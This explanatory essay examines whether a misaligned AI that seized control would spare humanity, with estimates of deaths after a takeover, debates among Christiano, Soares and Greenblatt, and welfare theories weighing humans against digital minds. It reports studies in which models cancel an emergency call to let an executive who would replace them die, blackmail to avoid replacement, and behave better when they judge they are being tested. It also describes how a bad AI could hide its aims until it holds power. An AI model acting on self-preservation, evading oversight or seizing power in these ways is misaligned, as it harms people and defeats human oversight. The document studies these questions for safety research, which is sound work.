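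During the exchange, Soares said he had become somewhat more inclined to think that an unfriendly AI with arbitrary drives would leave people alive but alter them to suit itself. Based on Christiano's argument, he thought the probability of this was at least one in a thousand, but he hadn't decided how much higher to go. Two years later, he and Yudkowsky still thought the hope that slight caring would lead to a good outcome was most likely an illusion. *Resources for Chapter 5*, the companion's introduction to this part of their case, includes among its central points that AI is unlikely to care about humans even slightly.

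*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful about the quality of life under an AI that has decided to keep humanity. It argues that the AI would have no reason to care for people any less well than the resources it has set aside allow. Soares agrees that a superintelligence would be able to work out what is good for people, but he worries that it might have slightly different aims for them and use its skill to pursue those instead.

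### Would slight concern last?

Even if the first AIs care slightly about humans, later ones might not. If AIs build new AIs for many generations while competing for resources, those that spend nothing on humans could gradually displace those that spend a little. A contributor to a later debate about slightly "nice" AIs argued that slight concern would survive only if AIs learned to coordinate before much of this selection happened, or if one AI gained a decisive lead.

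Greenblatt replied that an AI with patient aims could compete as hard as any other, then act on its concern for humans once its position was secure. Selection would favour AIs that *behave* as if they want long-term power, and an AI that plans to use a billionth of what it gains to help humans can behave that way. Waiting doesn't work if humans need protection while the AIs are still competing. An AI might then have to give up a large part of its eventual share to keep the Earth habitable, in which case a *w* of one millionth would be far too low.

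Thinking for longer could also change an AI's values. Oliver Habryka expects that reflection may end special concern for beings that already exist, whereas Christiano doubts that humans would lose most of theirs by reflecting. A successor might also intend to protect humans but never get around to it. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations almost never do a good job of pursuing extremely small priorities unrelated to their other work, even when these would take few resources. He thinks a successor is unlikely to fail in this way, partly because an AI managing a huge industrial expansion might be better than humans at attending to small matters.

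### Reasons that don't require concern

An AI that didn't care about humans might still spare them for its own benefit. Ordinary trade is a weak reason, because a stronger party gains from trading with a weaker one only if it can't do better by taking the resources the weaker one lives on. Yudkowsky notes that the economics of trade didn't save horses from the glue factory once people had cars. But aliens might someday trade for living humans, or for records of their brains. Some writers also take seriously the idea of acausal trade, in which parties that can't communicate each work out what the other would do and keep to a bargain on that basis. For example, humans who kept control of their AI in another branch of reality might reward AIs elsewhere for sparing people. Christiano suggests that humans could also simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and give resources to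 those that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a test would have a reason to spend a tiny share of its resources on humans. *Message to Any Future AI* argues directly to AIs that even a paperclip maximizer would serve its own interests by preserving human lives. These arguments work only if someone has both resources and a wish for humans to survive, and if the AI finds the reasoning convincing. Soares has said that one common version of the reasoning looks like "mumbojumbo" to him when he examines it closely.

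### How likely is mass death after a takeover?

The published estimates all assume that a misaligned AI has taken over. Some give the chance of a particular death toll, while others give the share of people who would die, averaged over all possible outcomes.

| Who | Estimate, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | About a 50% chance that billions die |
| A commenter in the same thread, at first | 50% chance that over 99% of people die; about 33% that everyone does |
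| The same commenter, after revising | 40% chance that over half of people die; 20% that over 99% do |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | About 50% of people die on average; 25% chance of extinction |
| A later response to Greenblatt | About 89% of people die on average |

Christiano expects most of this danger to come from conflict, either among AIs or between AIs and humans, and from AIs with preferences that happen to be bad for people. He thinks an AI that doesn't care about people at all and kills them for their resources is possible but less likely than any of these. So his 50% estimate is consistent with a good chance that the AI is slightly kind, because slight kindness does little to prevent deaths in a war.

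Greenblatt's estimate of the extinction risk depends heavily on whether the AI has even a slight motive to keep humans alive. He gives an 85% chance that it has at least a small one, whether from its own values or from trade. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, for example because the AI is impatient or caught in an uncoordinated race. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, which he rounds to a 70% chance that a small motive is present and sufficient. After allowing for a larger motive and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. Most of the other ten percentage points in his 25% total come from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill people.

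The reader who proposed the units of value for humans and stars broadly accepts this reasoning, but gives at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would have any such motive. Only about one percentage point of that comes from the AI's own preferences, and most of the rest comes from possible dealings with aliens. Combining this estimate with Greenblatt's other figure lowers the chance that a small motive is present and sufficient from about 70% to 8–12%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about how likely an AI is to have such a motive, which nobody knows how to measure.

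The response that arrives at 89% questions whether an AI would weigh galaxies against human lives. It suggests that a misaligned AI might instead make a discovery in physics that overturns its understanding of the world and makes it determined to kill everyone, even at great sacrifice and risk to itself. The decision rule would not predict such an AI's behavior. The response gives a 29% overall chance of extinction or of a tiny group of survivors kept as if in a zoo, 8% for a death toll between 1% and 99%, and 63% for fewer deaths than that. These figures yield 89% if takeovers make up exactly the first two outcomes and half of people die on average in the second. But that would leave out any AI that takes over and kills almost nobody, the possibility Christiano's argument is meant to support.

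Greenblatt counts people as killed if an AI alters them without their informed consent, either so drastically that they become extremely different people or in a way they would consider as bad as dying. An AI that kept every human body alive but rewired every brain to approve of it could therefore count as having killed everyone. Soares's move towards AIs that warp humans instead of killing them would do little to lower an estimate that uses this definition.

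## What would killing or sparing humans reveal about a successor's values?

An AI that killed everyone after securing its position would have ended eight billion lives for perhaps a billionth more resources. Few people would trust such an AI to do something wonderful with the rest of the galaxy, because they would infer from how it treated humans how it would use its power everywhere else.

If an AI weighs only its concern for humans against the resources they need, it kills them only if *w*, the share of its resources that it would give up for their survival, is smaller than *c*, the share that their survival takes. If *c* is a billionth, killing them shows that *w* is below a billionth, so the AI is almost completely indifferent to them. Sparing them shows only that *w* is larger than *c*, which is true of an AI that loves humanity and also of one that cares about humanity a millionth as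 much as it cares about paperclips.

It is harder to infer from indifference towards humans that a successor's values are bad in general. Humans will probably be the first beings with wishes of their own that a successor has in its power. If it cared in general whether such beings get what they want, it would care about humans too. An AI that kills them therefore lacks this general concern or makes an exception for humans, and beings it creates or meets later could not rely on its concern either. But an AI might care only about its own kind, much as people care about each other but little about farm animals. A visitor who had seen only the slaughterhouses would be wrong to conclude that humans had built nothing worth having.

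Killing humans would also suggest recklessness. In a letter to future AIs, Chakrabarti (2025) argues that a successor should expect to learn far more than it knows now, and that bringing humanity back after destroying it would probably take a lot of resources. An AI that might later discover a reason to value humans can keep them alive in the meantime using almost none of its resources. If it kills them anyway, it either has no doubts about its judgement or doesn't mind being wrong, and either would be alarming in a successor that decides what happens to the galaxies.

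### An example with invented numbers

How much killing humans would reveal about a successor's values depends on how often good and bad successors would each do it. Nobody knows these rates, so the numbers here are invented. In this example, a successor is good if it would make something valuable of the future, and bad otherwise. Suppose an observer initially thinks a successor is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 5% of good successors and 50% of bad ones would kill humans even when sparing them would take almost no resources.

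Out of 100 good and 100 bad successors, 5 good ones and 50 bad ones would then kill humans. A successor that kills therefore has about a 9% chance of being good (5 out of 55). One that spares humans has about a 66% chance (95 out of 145). The table repeats the calculation for two other situations.

| Situation | Good successors that kill | Bad successors that kill | Chance that a killer is good | Chance that a sparer is good |
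|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure successor, sparing almost free | 5% | 50% | 9% | 66% |
| Fight for control, sparing risky | 30% | 90% | 25% | 88% |
| Secure successor, trained never to kill | 1% | 5% | 17% | 51% |

Killing humans is the strongest evidence of bad values when a successor could have spared them while giving up almost nothing. In a fight, killing is weaker evidence because more of the successors with good values would kill too. A successor that holds back at real risk to itself gives much better evidence of good values than one that gives up almost nothing by sparing humans. When training has produced a firm rule against killing, almost every successor obeys it whatever else it wants, so its restraint is little evidence of its other values.

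On this approach, a successor that kills humans could still be worthy. An observer who began 90% sure that a secure successor was good would still see a 47% chance that it was good after it killed everyone. People who think no successor that kills humans could be worthy need a different argument.

### How the evidence can mislead

People who judge a successor by whether it kills humans might reject one that would have built a good future. If a weak AI killed because it was losing a war, its conduct would reflect its situation as well as its values. An AI could also kill by accident, for example by misjudging how its factories would affect the climate. That would show incompetence more than indifference, although incompetence is also a reason not to entrust it with the future. An impartially benevolent AI might kill people because it expected to create many happier beings in their place. It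 would then be killing out of concern for others, so the deaths would not show that it lacked such concern.

They might also accept a successor that spares humans and then fills the universe with nothing of value. Apart from the risk of being in a simulated test, Chakrabarti offers several reasons for sparing humans that are meant to work on an AI that neither loves nor hates them:

- The AI's makers might have hidden safeguards inside it, or a rival AI aligned with humans might be in hiding.
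- Aliens might refuse to trust an AI that had destroyed its creators.
- The AI might one day need to understand other evolved species, and humans are a source of data about them.
- It might want the agents that it builds itself to follow a norm against eliminating one's creators.

None of these arguments gives an AI a reason to care how people's lives go, or to do anything worthwhile with distant stars. The more AIs with bad values they persuade, the less an AI's restraint reveals about its values.

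An AI could seem kind to humans when it is only waiting to use the Earth's resources. A reader of Christiano's 2018 essay on good successors imagined an AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist at the end of the universe. Because the Earth's iron would still be available later, this AI might leave it alone at first and start by keeping matter out of black holes. People could live alongside it for a very long time without its treatment of them revealing anything about its goal.

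Handing control to a bad successor is usually a worse mistake than turning down a good one, because a bad successor may never give control back. People who turn down a good one can still change their minds or build another.

### Christiano's simulated civilization

In his essay, Christiano proposes testing a successor before giving it power. He calls the proposal completely insane and implausible as a way of building AI, but he uses it to argue that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors.

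People would simulate an Earth and keep restarting the simulation until evolution produced a civilization. When that civilization was slightly less mature than ours, we would show it the real world and hand over control. The simulated people would be the AI, and because they run on computers, they might think a thousand times faster than we do, survive any ecological disaster, and keep pace with whatever AI they went on to build. Christiano therefore expects them to face a lower risk of extinction.

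If every civilization did this, each would give up its own planet and receive another from whoever was simulating it. Christiano thinks everyone would be better off with this shuffle than with a 10% chance of extinction. But generous civilizations would give their planets away, while selfish ones would keep theirs and gain a second. He therefore proposes releasing a simulated civilization only if it would do the same for others, including running the same test, because a civilization that gave control to anyone would soon pass the universe to strangers of unknown character.

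Civilizations would also have a selfish reason to take part. A civilization facing the choice can't tell whether it is running the test or taking it. If it is in a simulation, being generous will get it out. To keep it unsure, the testers would have to supply a convincing sky and fossil record. Christiano adds that this reasoning depends on how accurately the testers can read intentions, since a civilization might seem nice and later go back on the deal.

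Commenters mostly doubted that anyone could run the test. One noted that the definition is circular, because whether a civilization passes depends on whether it would pass others that would pass others in turn. The same commenter pointed out that fully simulating a civilization, including the simulations it runs, takes more computing power than that civilization has. Testers could therefore hand control only to civilizations smaller than their own, unless they predicted the crucial decision instead of watching it. Predicting an alien society's behavior might be about as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano replied that testers who could rerun evolution could also watch individuals and groups make the relevant choices under many conditions, and even recruit some of the aliens to explain what was happening. In the essay, he suggests that someone simulating humans might predict what the modern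 world would do without running more than 100,000 people at once.

*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary written partly with GPT-4, adds that the proposal relies heavily on the word "nice" without clearly defining it. It also objects that every restart would create and abandon whole populations of simulated people who could probably feel pain, which fits poorly with the aim of finding a successor that treats weaker beings well.

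Passing the test also wouldn't show that a successor would treat existing humans well. A civilization passes by being willing to give up its own world to strangers, but it could do that and still take over the Earth without considering the people who released it. Testers could check for this by simulating a weaker species alongside the civilization and observing how the civilization treats it. The proposal is most valuable because it would show how a candidate behaves when it believes it has real power, which is very hard to observe in any other way.

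### Keeping options open

Christiano prefers an aligned AI even to a successor that is probably good, because the aligned AI keeps other options open. To see what this could be worth, again with invented numbers, suppose a future in which people keep control through an aligned AI is worth 100, and a candidate successor has a 90% chance of producing a future worth 120 and a 10% chance of producing one worth nothing. Handing over control immediately has an expected value of 0.9 × 120, or 108, which is better than 100.

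People with an aligned AI could do better still by studying the candidate for as long as they needed and handing over control only if it turned out to be good. They would then have a 90% chance of getting 120 and a 10% chance of getting 100, for an average of 118. If they learned nothing, they could hand over control anyway and get the original 108. Even a long wait would lose only a tiny share of the reachable universe.

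These figures assume that people can build an aligned AI safely. If trying to build one carried a 10% risk of extinction, its expected value would fall from 118 to about 106, slightly below that of immediate handover. In this example, the two are equal at a risk of about 8.5%. A good successor becomes a more attractive fallback as alignment gets riskier. The argument also assumes that whoever controls the aligned AI will use the time to think. If a small group used it to impose their own views forever, everyone else would lose that option.

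An unaligned AI could lock in its own aims, and keeping humans alive would not solve this if they could not change the AI's course.

### How current models weigh human lives

Nobody can run Christiano's test, but researchers can measure the preferences in existing models' answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500. They presented each pair in both orders, then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. The predicted chance that a language model chooses *x* over *y* is Φ((*μx* − *μy*) / √(*σx*² + *σy*²)), where Φ converts the gap in average utility, relative to the random variation, into a probability. The fit was better for larger language models, so their choices were more like those of an agent with consistent preferences.

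The team fitted a curve of the form *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of saving *N* members of a given group, which let them calculate how many people from one group were worth as much as a given number from another. In the utilities fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and the model's own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American. More encouragingly, the larger models tended to rank outcomes lower if they gave an AI coercive power.

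The logarithm makes it risky to extend these results to humanity as a whole. Doubling the number of people saved always adds the same amount, *a* ln 2. Taken literally, the formula makes saving two people instead of one as great an improvement as saving eight billion instead of four billion.

A more basic objection is that the models had to state a preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two scales. It favoured some nationalities on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale. Their experiment didn't retest whether the model puts itself above people, but that result came from the same kind of forced choice. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that the problem is widespread. When 24 models could answer that they had no preference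 or that it depends, between 48.2% and 100% of their stated preferences were neutral.

It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what models do. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found no link between models' preferences and the quality of their work. Its main comparison used 8,400 pairs of work, with one piece in each pair associated with an outcome the model ranked high and the other with an outcome it ranked low. Judges who didn't know which was which showed no overall preference for the work associated with the high-ranked outcome.

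Even if we knew exactly how much an AI valued its own wellbeing relative to a person's, we couldn't reliably predict whether it would kill everyone. An AI could value its own wellbeing ten times as much as a person's and still spare all of humanity if doing so took only a billionth of its resources. Forced choices resemble a war, in which the AI must choose between itself and people, more than they resemble the period after a secure takeover.

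### Tests with a chance to kill

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models' actions instead of their stated preferences. In the most extreme scenario, a model plays an AI that handles a fictional company's email and is instructed to serve American interests. An executive is about to replace the AI with a system that has different goals. He then ends up in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, which triggers an automatic emergency call. The model can cancel the call, but its instructions allow this only if it is certain the alarm is false.

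| Model | Share of 100 runs in which it cancelled the call |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About 0% |

Anthropic left out any model that cancelled the call in more than 1% of control runs, in which the model had no reason to want the executive dead. So these ten models almost never let him die when they had nothing to gain. The test is therefore better evidence of what they do in a conflict than of what a secure AI would do if it could spare people while giving up almost nothing, which is the case that matters most to the evidential argument. A related blackmail test had a similar pattern. None of the 16 models blackmailed anyone when there was no threat to the model and no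 clash of goals. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs when both were present, and in 37% even after the researchers added explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or endanger people.

Anthropic calls the lethal scenario "extremely contrived", and people disagree about what such tests show. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Mowshowitz recounts that the blogger nostalgebraist seems to think an AI would be right to resort to blackmail in some scenarios, whereas Mowshowitz and Anthropic want it to refuse even in unrealistic ones. Some of the models may have been playing a part. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think Claude treated such prompts as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If the models were playing a part, the results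 are poor evidence about their values, but people would be no safer under a successor that killed them because it was acting out a story.

Small changes in wording can also matter a great deal. *From 8B to Frontier* followed earlier work by the same authors, in which a more permissive system prompt raised the blackmail rate of one small model, Ministral 8B, from 18% to 68%. The newer paper repeated the blackmail test on 22 models, collecting about 7,000 responses. More recently, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on four models, three times with each of two prompting styles. None of the 48 responses went through with the harmful act, although some hit a length limit while refusing. According to the paper, a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

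Some of the improvement comes from training. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have stopped blackmailing in tests and achieved perfect scores on Anthropic's agentic misalignment evaluation. How much we can infer from a good score depends on how the model was trained. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on thousands of examples of an AI refusing temptations very similar to those in three tests, its average rate of misbehaviour in those tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values brought the rate down to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, produced the same improvement and better results on a broader assessment.

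Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained directly on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. Similarly, if a successor were trained never to kill, its restraint would reveal little about anything that rule doesn't cover. Later models' good scores are better evidence of their values because they came from broader training.

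### Why good behaviour without power shows little

Today's AIs have reasons to behave well whatever they value, because people can retrain them or switch them off. A long clean record is evidence of good values only if an AI with bad values would sometimes slip. Suppose a bad AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving itself away each day, while a good one never did anything suspicious. The bad AI would have about a 37% chance of going 1,000 days without giving itself away, so an observer who started out 50% confident that an AI was good should be about 73% confident after that many clean days. But a bad AI that understood its position and waited would always have a clean record, so an observer could not distinguish it from a good one however long the record was.

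Knowing about tests can have a similar effect. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it said were real and 6.5% of those it said were tests. This is what one would expect if the belief made the difference, but it isn't proof, because models' written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives their behaviour.

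When an AI lacks power, its bad behaviour is usually more informative than its good behaviour, because it had reasons to behave well. But measured rates of bad behaviour can mislead. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) stress in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that they searched for failures in newer models and tailored some scenarios to the models they were studying, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they hadn't found the scenarios in which it fails. They also ran each scenario just 20 times per model. By the method they use for their error bars, a model that never fails in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 16%.

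No current model has been in the position of an AI that has really taken over. Researchers could try to imitate that position with the simulated takeovers that Christiano suggests. An AI that suspected it was being tested might spare people in the simulation, and it might spare them after a real takeover for the same reason. Sparing them therefore would not show whether it would do anything good with the rest of the universe.

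## Could the good a successor does outweigh the loss of existing humans?

Someone who judges a successor by impartial value counts every being's welfare equally, whether the being already exists or could be created. The eight billion people alive today are then a very small part of what is at stake. The simplest such theory is the total view, on which the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. Every good life adds to the total, no matter who lives it or whether someone else had to die to make room.

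### The comparison on the total view

Suppose a successor could create a future worth *V* good lives by using all the resources within its reach. Sparing humans would take up a share *c* of those resources but add *H* lives' worth of value, because the humans would go on living. The total value would be (1 − *c*)*V* + *H* if it spared them and *V* if it didn't, so sparing them is better only if *H* > *cV*.

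Ord's lower estimate is that 10²¹ stars are within reach. If each star only ever supports ten billion good lives, which is a very cautious assumption, *V* is 10³¹ lives. If sparing humans delays the successor by a month, *c* is one part in 60 billion, and the loss, *cV*, is about 1.7 × 10²⁰ lives. That is about 20 billion times the eight billion lives saved by sparing everyone now alive. With these figures, a strict maximizer of total welfare would delay its expansion by at most about an eighth of a millisecond to save humanity.

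More generous assumptions about humans barely strengthen the case for delay. If people kept the solar system and had descendants there for billions of years, *H* would be far larger, but the 17 billion stars lost to the delay could have supported descendants too. A month's delay would be worthwhile only if the whole reachable universe held fewer than one good life for every two stars.

The result depends on the successor producing welfare. If its civilization contained no beings whose lives could go well or badly, *V* would be zero and any positive *H* would be enough. The result also ignores any effect humans might have on everything else. A month's delay would be worthwhile if human survival improved the rest of the future by more than one part in 60 billion, perhaps because people noticed something the successor had missed. But an equally small chance that humans would ruin everything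 would be an equally strong reason not to spare them. On the total view, whether to spare humanity therefore depends almost entirely on side effects too small to estimate, and hardly at all on what existing people would lose.

### How much welfare could a successor create?

The estimate of ten billion lives per star may be far too low. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) give several reasons to think that digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", beings superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. One reason is that digital minds could take far fewer resources to support. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would yield 120 times as much life. In the example above, humans would then fall short by a factor of about 2.5 trillion.

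Digital minds could also have more intense pleasures than humans do. Evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal matters that much. Designers could give digital minds pleasures as strong as the worst torments. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, they could also design minds whose wishes are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Many people would take that as a reason to doubt this theory of well-being rather than to build such minds.

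Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one year. But running a mind twice as fast takes nearly twice the hardware, so speeding minds up mostly divides the same amount of experience among fewer individuals.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that the original paper conflates two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. A digital mind could benefit more than any human from the same resources, or there could be a great many digital minds. The total view treats these the same, but someone who thinks that one person's large loss can matter more than any number of small gains might reject the second and still be troubled by the first.

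### Do rival views give a different answer?

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, argues that almost none of the theories on which only welfare matters would protect humanity, though many people who reject the total view might expect some rival theory to do so. He assumes that the resources needed for one happy human could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times that person's well-being. He then considers what he calls Beneficent Replacement, the principle that a population containing a happy human is worse than an otherwise identical population with ten such super-beneficiaries in that human's place.

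If that is true, replacing humans one at a time makes the world better at every step, so the last world, which has no humans, is better than all the others. Anyone who thinks some mixture of humans and super-beneficiaries would be at least as good as that world has to reject the principle.

Most theories of how to weigh well-being imply that replacing a human with ten super-beneficiaries, beings with far more well-being than humans, would be an improvement. The replacement raises both total and average well-being. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, only makes the improvement smaller. If each individual contributes the square root of their well-being, a human with one unit contributes 1, while ten super-beneficiaries with 100 units each contribute 10 × √100, or 100. Even if well-being above the best human level counted for nothing, ten beings at that level would be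 better than one.

Diminishing returns, where each additional life matters less when there are already many, don't automatically favor sparing humans either. If the successor applies them to the total number of lives, human and otherwise, a larger total is still better, so the test is still whether *H* exceeds *cV*. Diminishing returns help humans only if their survival counts separately. For example, if the value of the distant future rises by one point for every tenfold increase in the number of lives, 10³¹ lives score 31, and a month's delay lowers that score by about seven trillionths of a point. Sparing humans is then better if their survival has a separate value of more than that.

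A successor with several independent values might preserve humans even if replacing them would increase total welfare. It could value knowledge, beauty and the continued existence of its makers as well as welfare. Hong cites Aquinas's remark that although an angel is better than a stone, it doesn't follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone. Having several values protects humans only if those values are separate. If the successor combines them into a single measure, and each additional star it uses adds more welfare, welfare will eventually outweigh the other values.

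### Priority to people who already exist

Another response is to care more about people who exist than about people who could be created. Giving existing people extra weight is not enough on its own, because in the example above each of them would have to count for more than 20 billion possible people.

A strong person-affecting view goes further, holding that one outcome can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for somebody. The lives prevented by a month's delay would then be no loss, since people who never exist are not worse off. But existing people who die early are worse off, so a successor that killed them to create happier beings would harm billions of people without making anybody better off.

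This answer is clear, but the view has implausible consequences in other cases. Hong describes the following choice, based on an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit.

| Policy | Present people | Future people A | Future people B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve the environment | 100 | never exist | 100 |
| Exploit it | 110 | 50 | never exist |

Most people think conserving is better. But on a strong person-affecting view, exploitation is not worse, because it benefits the present population and the people in group A would otherwise never have existed.

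The view also makes many outcomes impossible to rank. If adding a happy being to the world leaves it exactly as good as before, then adding a much happier version of the same being should too. Yet the world with the happier version is plainly better. To avoid this contradiction, the view's defenders have to say that the worlds with and without the new being are incomparable. Weaker versions avoid these problems by making the effects on existing people only one consideration among several, but then a large enough gain in total welfare could still outweigh the deaths.

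Hong rejects the strong view because he wants to show that it would be worse for humanity to have no future, and the view doesn't favour future humans over future AIs, since neither exist yet. That objection matters less here, because the view does much better at protecting people already alive, at least at first. Once digital minds exist, they have the same priority as existing humans. Because they can run faster, each could gain thousands of years of experience from resources that would give a human very little. Existing humans could therefore still be outweighed by a trillion minds the successor has already created, even though the view protects them from being outweighed by minds it might create.

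### Hong's priority for groups

Hong's own theory applies diminishing returns to groups. He thinks we already care about groups as well as individuals. In one of his examples, a nature reserve would give 100 polar bears five units of well-being each per year, while a shopping mall on the same land would wipe out the bears and give 1,000 people one unit each. The mall would produce twice as much well-being, but many people would think building it was the worse choice.

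His formula adds up the well-being within each group, applies a function *g* to each sum, and adds the results. Because *g* rises more slowly as well-being increases, an extra unit counts for less in a group that already has a lot. Suppose humans get *x* percent of all resources and super-beneficiaries, who are 1,000 times as efficient at turning resources into well-being, get *y* percent. If *g* is the square root, the best division maximizes √(1000*y*) + √*x*, where *x* + *y* = 100. The maximum is at *y* = 1000*x*, so humans get about 0.1%. If super-beneficiaries were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get about 0.01%. If *g* is a logarithm, the efficiency advantage only adds a constant, so the best division is half each.

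Replacing all humans would then be worse than keeping some, provided the two worlds can be compared. Hong adds a rule, the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, under which populations that contain different groups are incomparable. Without it, slightly oppressing a society's bald members might seem to improve the society, because this would split one group into two, each with its own diminishing returns. The rule also means that people have no reason to create super-beneficiaries. But once super-beneficiaries exist, a world they share with humans and a world in which humans have died out contain the same two groups, because humans existed in both, so the worlds can be compared and the one without humans is worse.

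Hong admits that some of the consequences are unattractive:

- Because new groups make worlds incomparable, forming a group by oppressing people doesn't make the world better, but it doesn't make it worse either.
- Deciding whether an Egyptian or someone else should get a chocolate bar could depend on how well ancient Egyptians lived. Hong is content with this, because he thinks a group's history can matter, as it does in the case of reparations.
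- If a huge population has lives barely worth living and a handful of royals live splendidly, it could be better to create one more royal with a passable life than to double everyone else's well-being. The huge group has so much well-being in total that more of it hardly counts.

The theory's verdict also depends on what counts as a group. If everyone is a group of one, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism and no longer protects humans. Hong suggests that relevant groups are usually those that help explain large differences in well-being, but he leaves a full theory for later. He also takes it as fixed that sacrificing humanity would be wrong, and chooses his principles partly because they protect humanity. This is a reasonable way to find out what a welfare-based defence of humans would require, but it won't persuade someone who doubts the starting point.

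Hong's theory protects existing people less than it first appears to, because it gives weight to humanity as a group. A successor could kill everyone now alive, breed new humans from stored cells and give them 0.1% of the universe, and the group would do very well. Someone who objects to killing the people alive today therefore needs a reason that concerns those people in particular. The figures also depend on humans expanding beyond Earth. If humans kept only the sunlight that reaches Earth, out of the light of 10²¹ stars like the Sun, their contribution on the square-root version would be about 400,000 times too small to justify a month's delay.

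### Leaving humans a ten-thousandth

Hong notes that the 0.01% share matches a guess by Shulman and Bostrom, who suggested giving humanity 0.01% of resources and super-beneficiaries the rest. On Ord's lower estimate, 0.01% of the reachable stars is 10¹⁷ stars, or about 12 million for every person alive. That share is far more than humanity would need just to survive, and several million times the share lost to a month's delay.

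The compromise is not optimal under the total view. In the earlier example, the human share could have supported 10²⁷ good lives, and a strict maximizer would give it to super-beneficiaries if they would use it more efficiently. The compromise makes more sense for a successor that isn't certain which moral view is right, or that has to live with others who disagree. It achieves at least 99.99% of the value possible under the total view, while existing people get far more than they need to live well. A successor that was 99% confident in the total view and divided its resources in proportion to its confidence would have 1% left for other views, a hundred times what the compromise requires.

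That reasoning treats each moral view as if it had its own budget. A successor could instead multiply its confidence in each view by the amount of value at stake according to that view. The total view would then usually win, even if the successor thought it fairly unlikely, because the value at stake under it can be enormous. There is no generally accepted method of handling moral uncertainty, so the successor's uncertainty alone is not enough to justify the compromise.

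Humans would also have to keep their share. Software can be copied quickly, and a digital population that doubled every year would be about a trillion times larger after 40 years. If every individual got an equal share, humans would soon have almost nothing, so a lasting arrangement would have to set aside a fixed share for humans or limit copying. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that wars, revolutions and seizures of property could happen on digital timescales. If events moved a thousand times faster than now, a human would have to survive 80,000 years' worth of upheavals to live to 80. They conclude that human security would require an extremely stable peace.

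They also think people should prefer to create minds whose preferences don't strongly conflict with the existing population's, especially if the new minds will be powerful. A successor that wants every star used for maximum welfare fails this test, because its preferences conflict with those of anyone who wants to keep a star for another use.

### Barnett's three perspectives

The comparison so far is based on the assumption that the successor would create a great deal of welfare. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has argued that this is quite possible even if the successor is unaligned. He compares three moral perspectives on unaligned AI and asks what each implies for alignment work and for slowing AI down.

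| Perspective | Value of aligning AI | Value of delaying AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism, with a focus on the long term | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear, plausibly about neutral if the aim is alignment |
| Preserving the human species | Clearly positive | Clearly positive if the risk to the species is more than negligible |
| Priority to people alive now or soon | Clearly positive | Probably negative if the risk of extinction or something similar is below one in three |

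Barnett rejects the second perspective and finds the other two most compelling. On the first, he argues that an unaligned AI might well be conscious. Octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a very simple flatworm, so consciousness may arise fairly easily in complex minds. AIs trained on human writing would also pick up human concepts of what is valuable. Humans aren't reliable utilitarians themselves. Most want to preserve wild nature, for instance, even where a utilitarian might prefer data centres full of happy minds.

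Ryan Greenblatt disagreed with Barnett about where most of the value would come from. If welfare is what matters, he argued, most of it will come from beings who deliberately try to create extremely good lives, because resources used this way can produce far more welfare than those used for ordinary economic activity. The important question is then whether humans or unaligned AIs are more likely to try. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to converge on values fairly close to his own, and is less confident that AIs would. Barnett replied that he saw no strong case for this difference.

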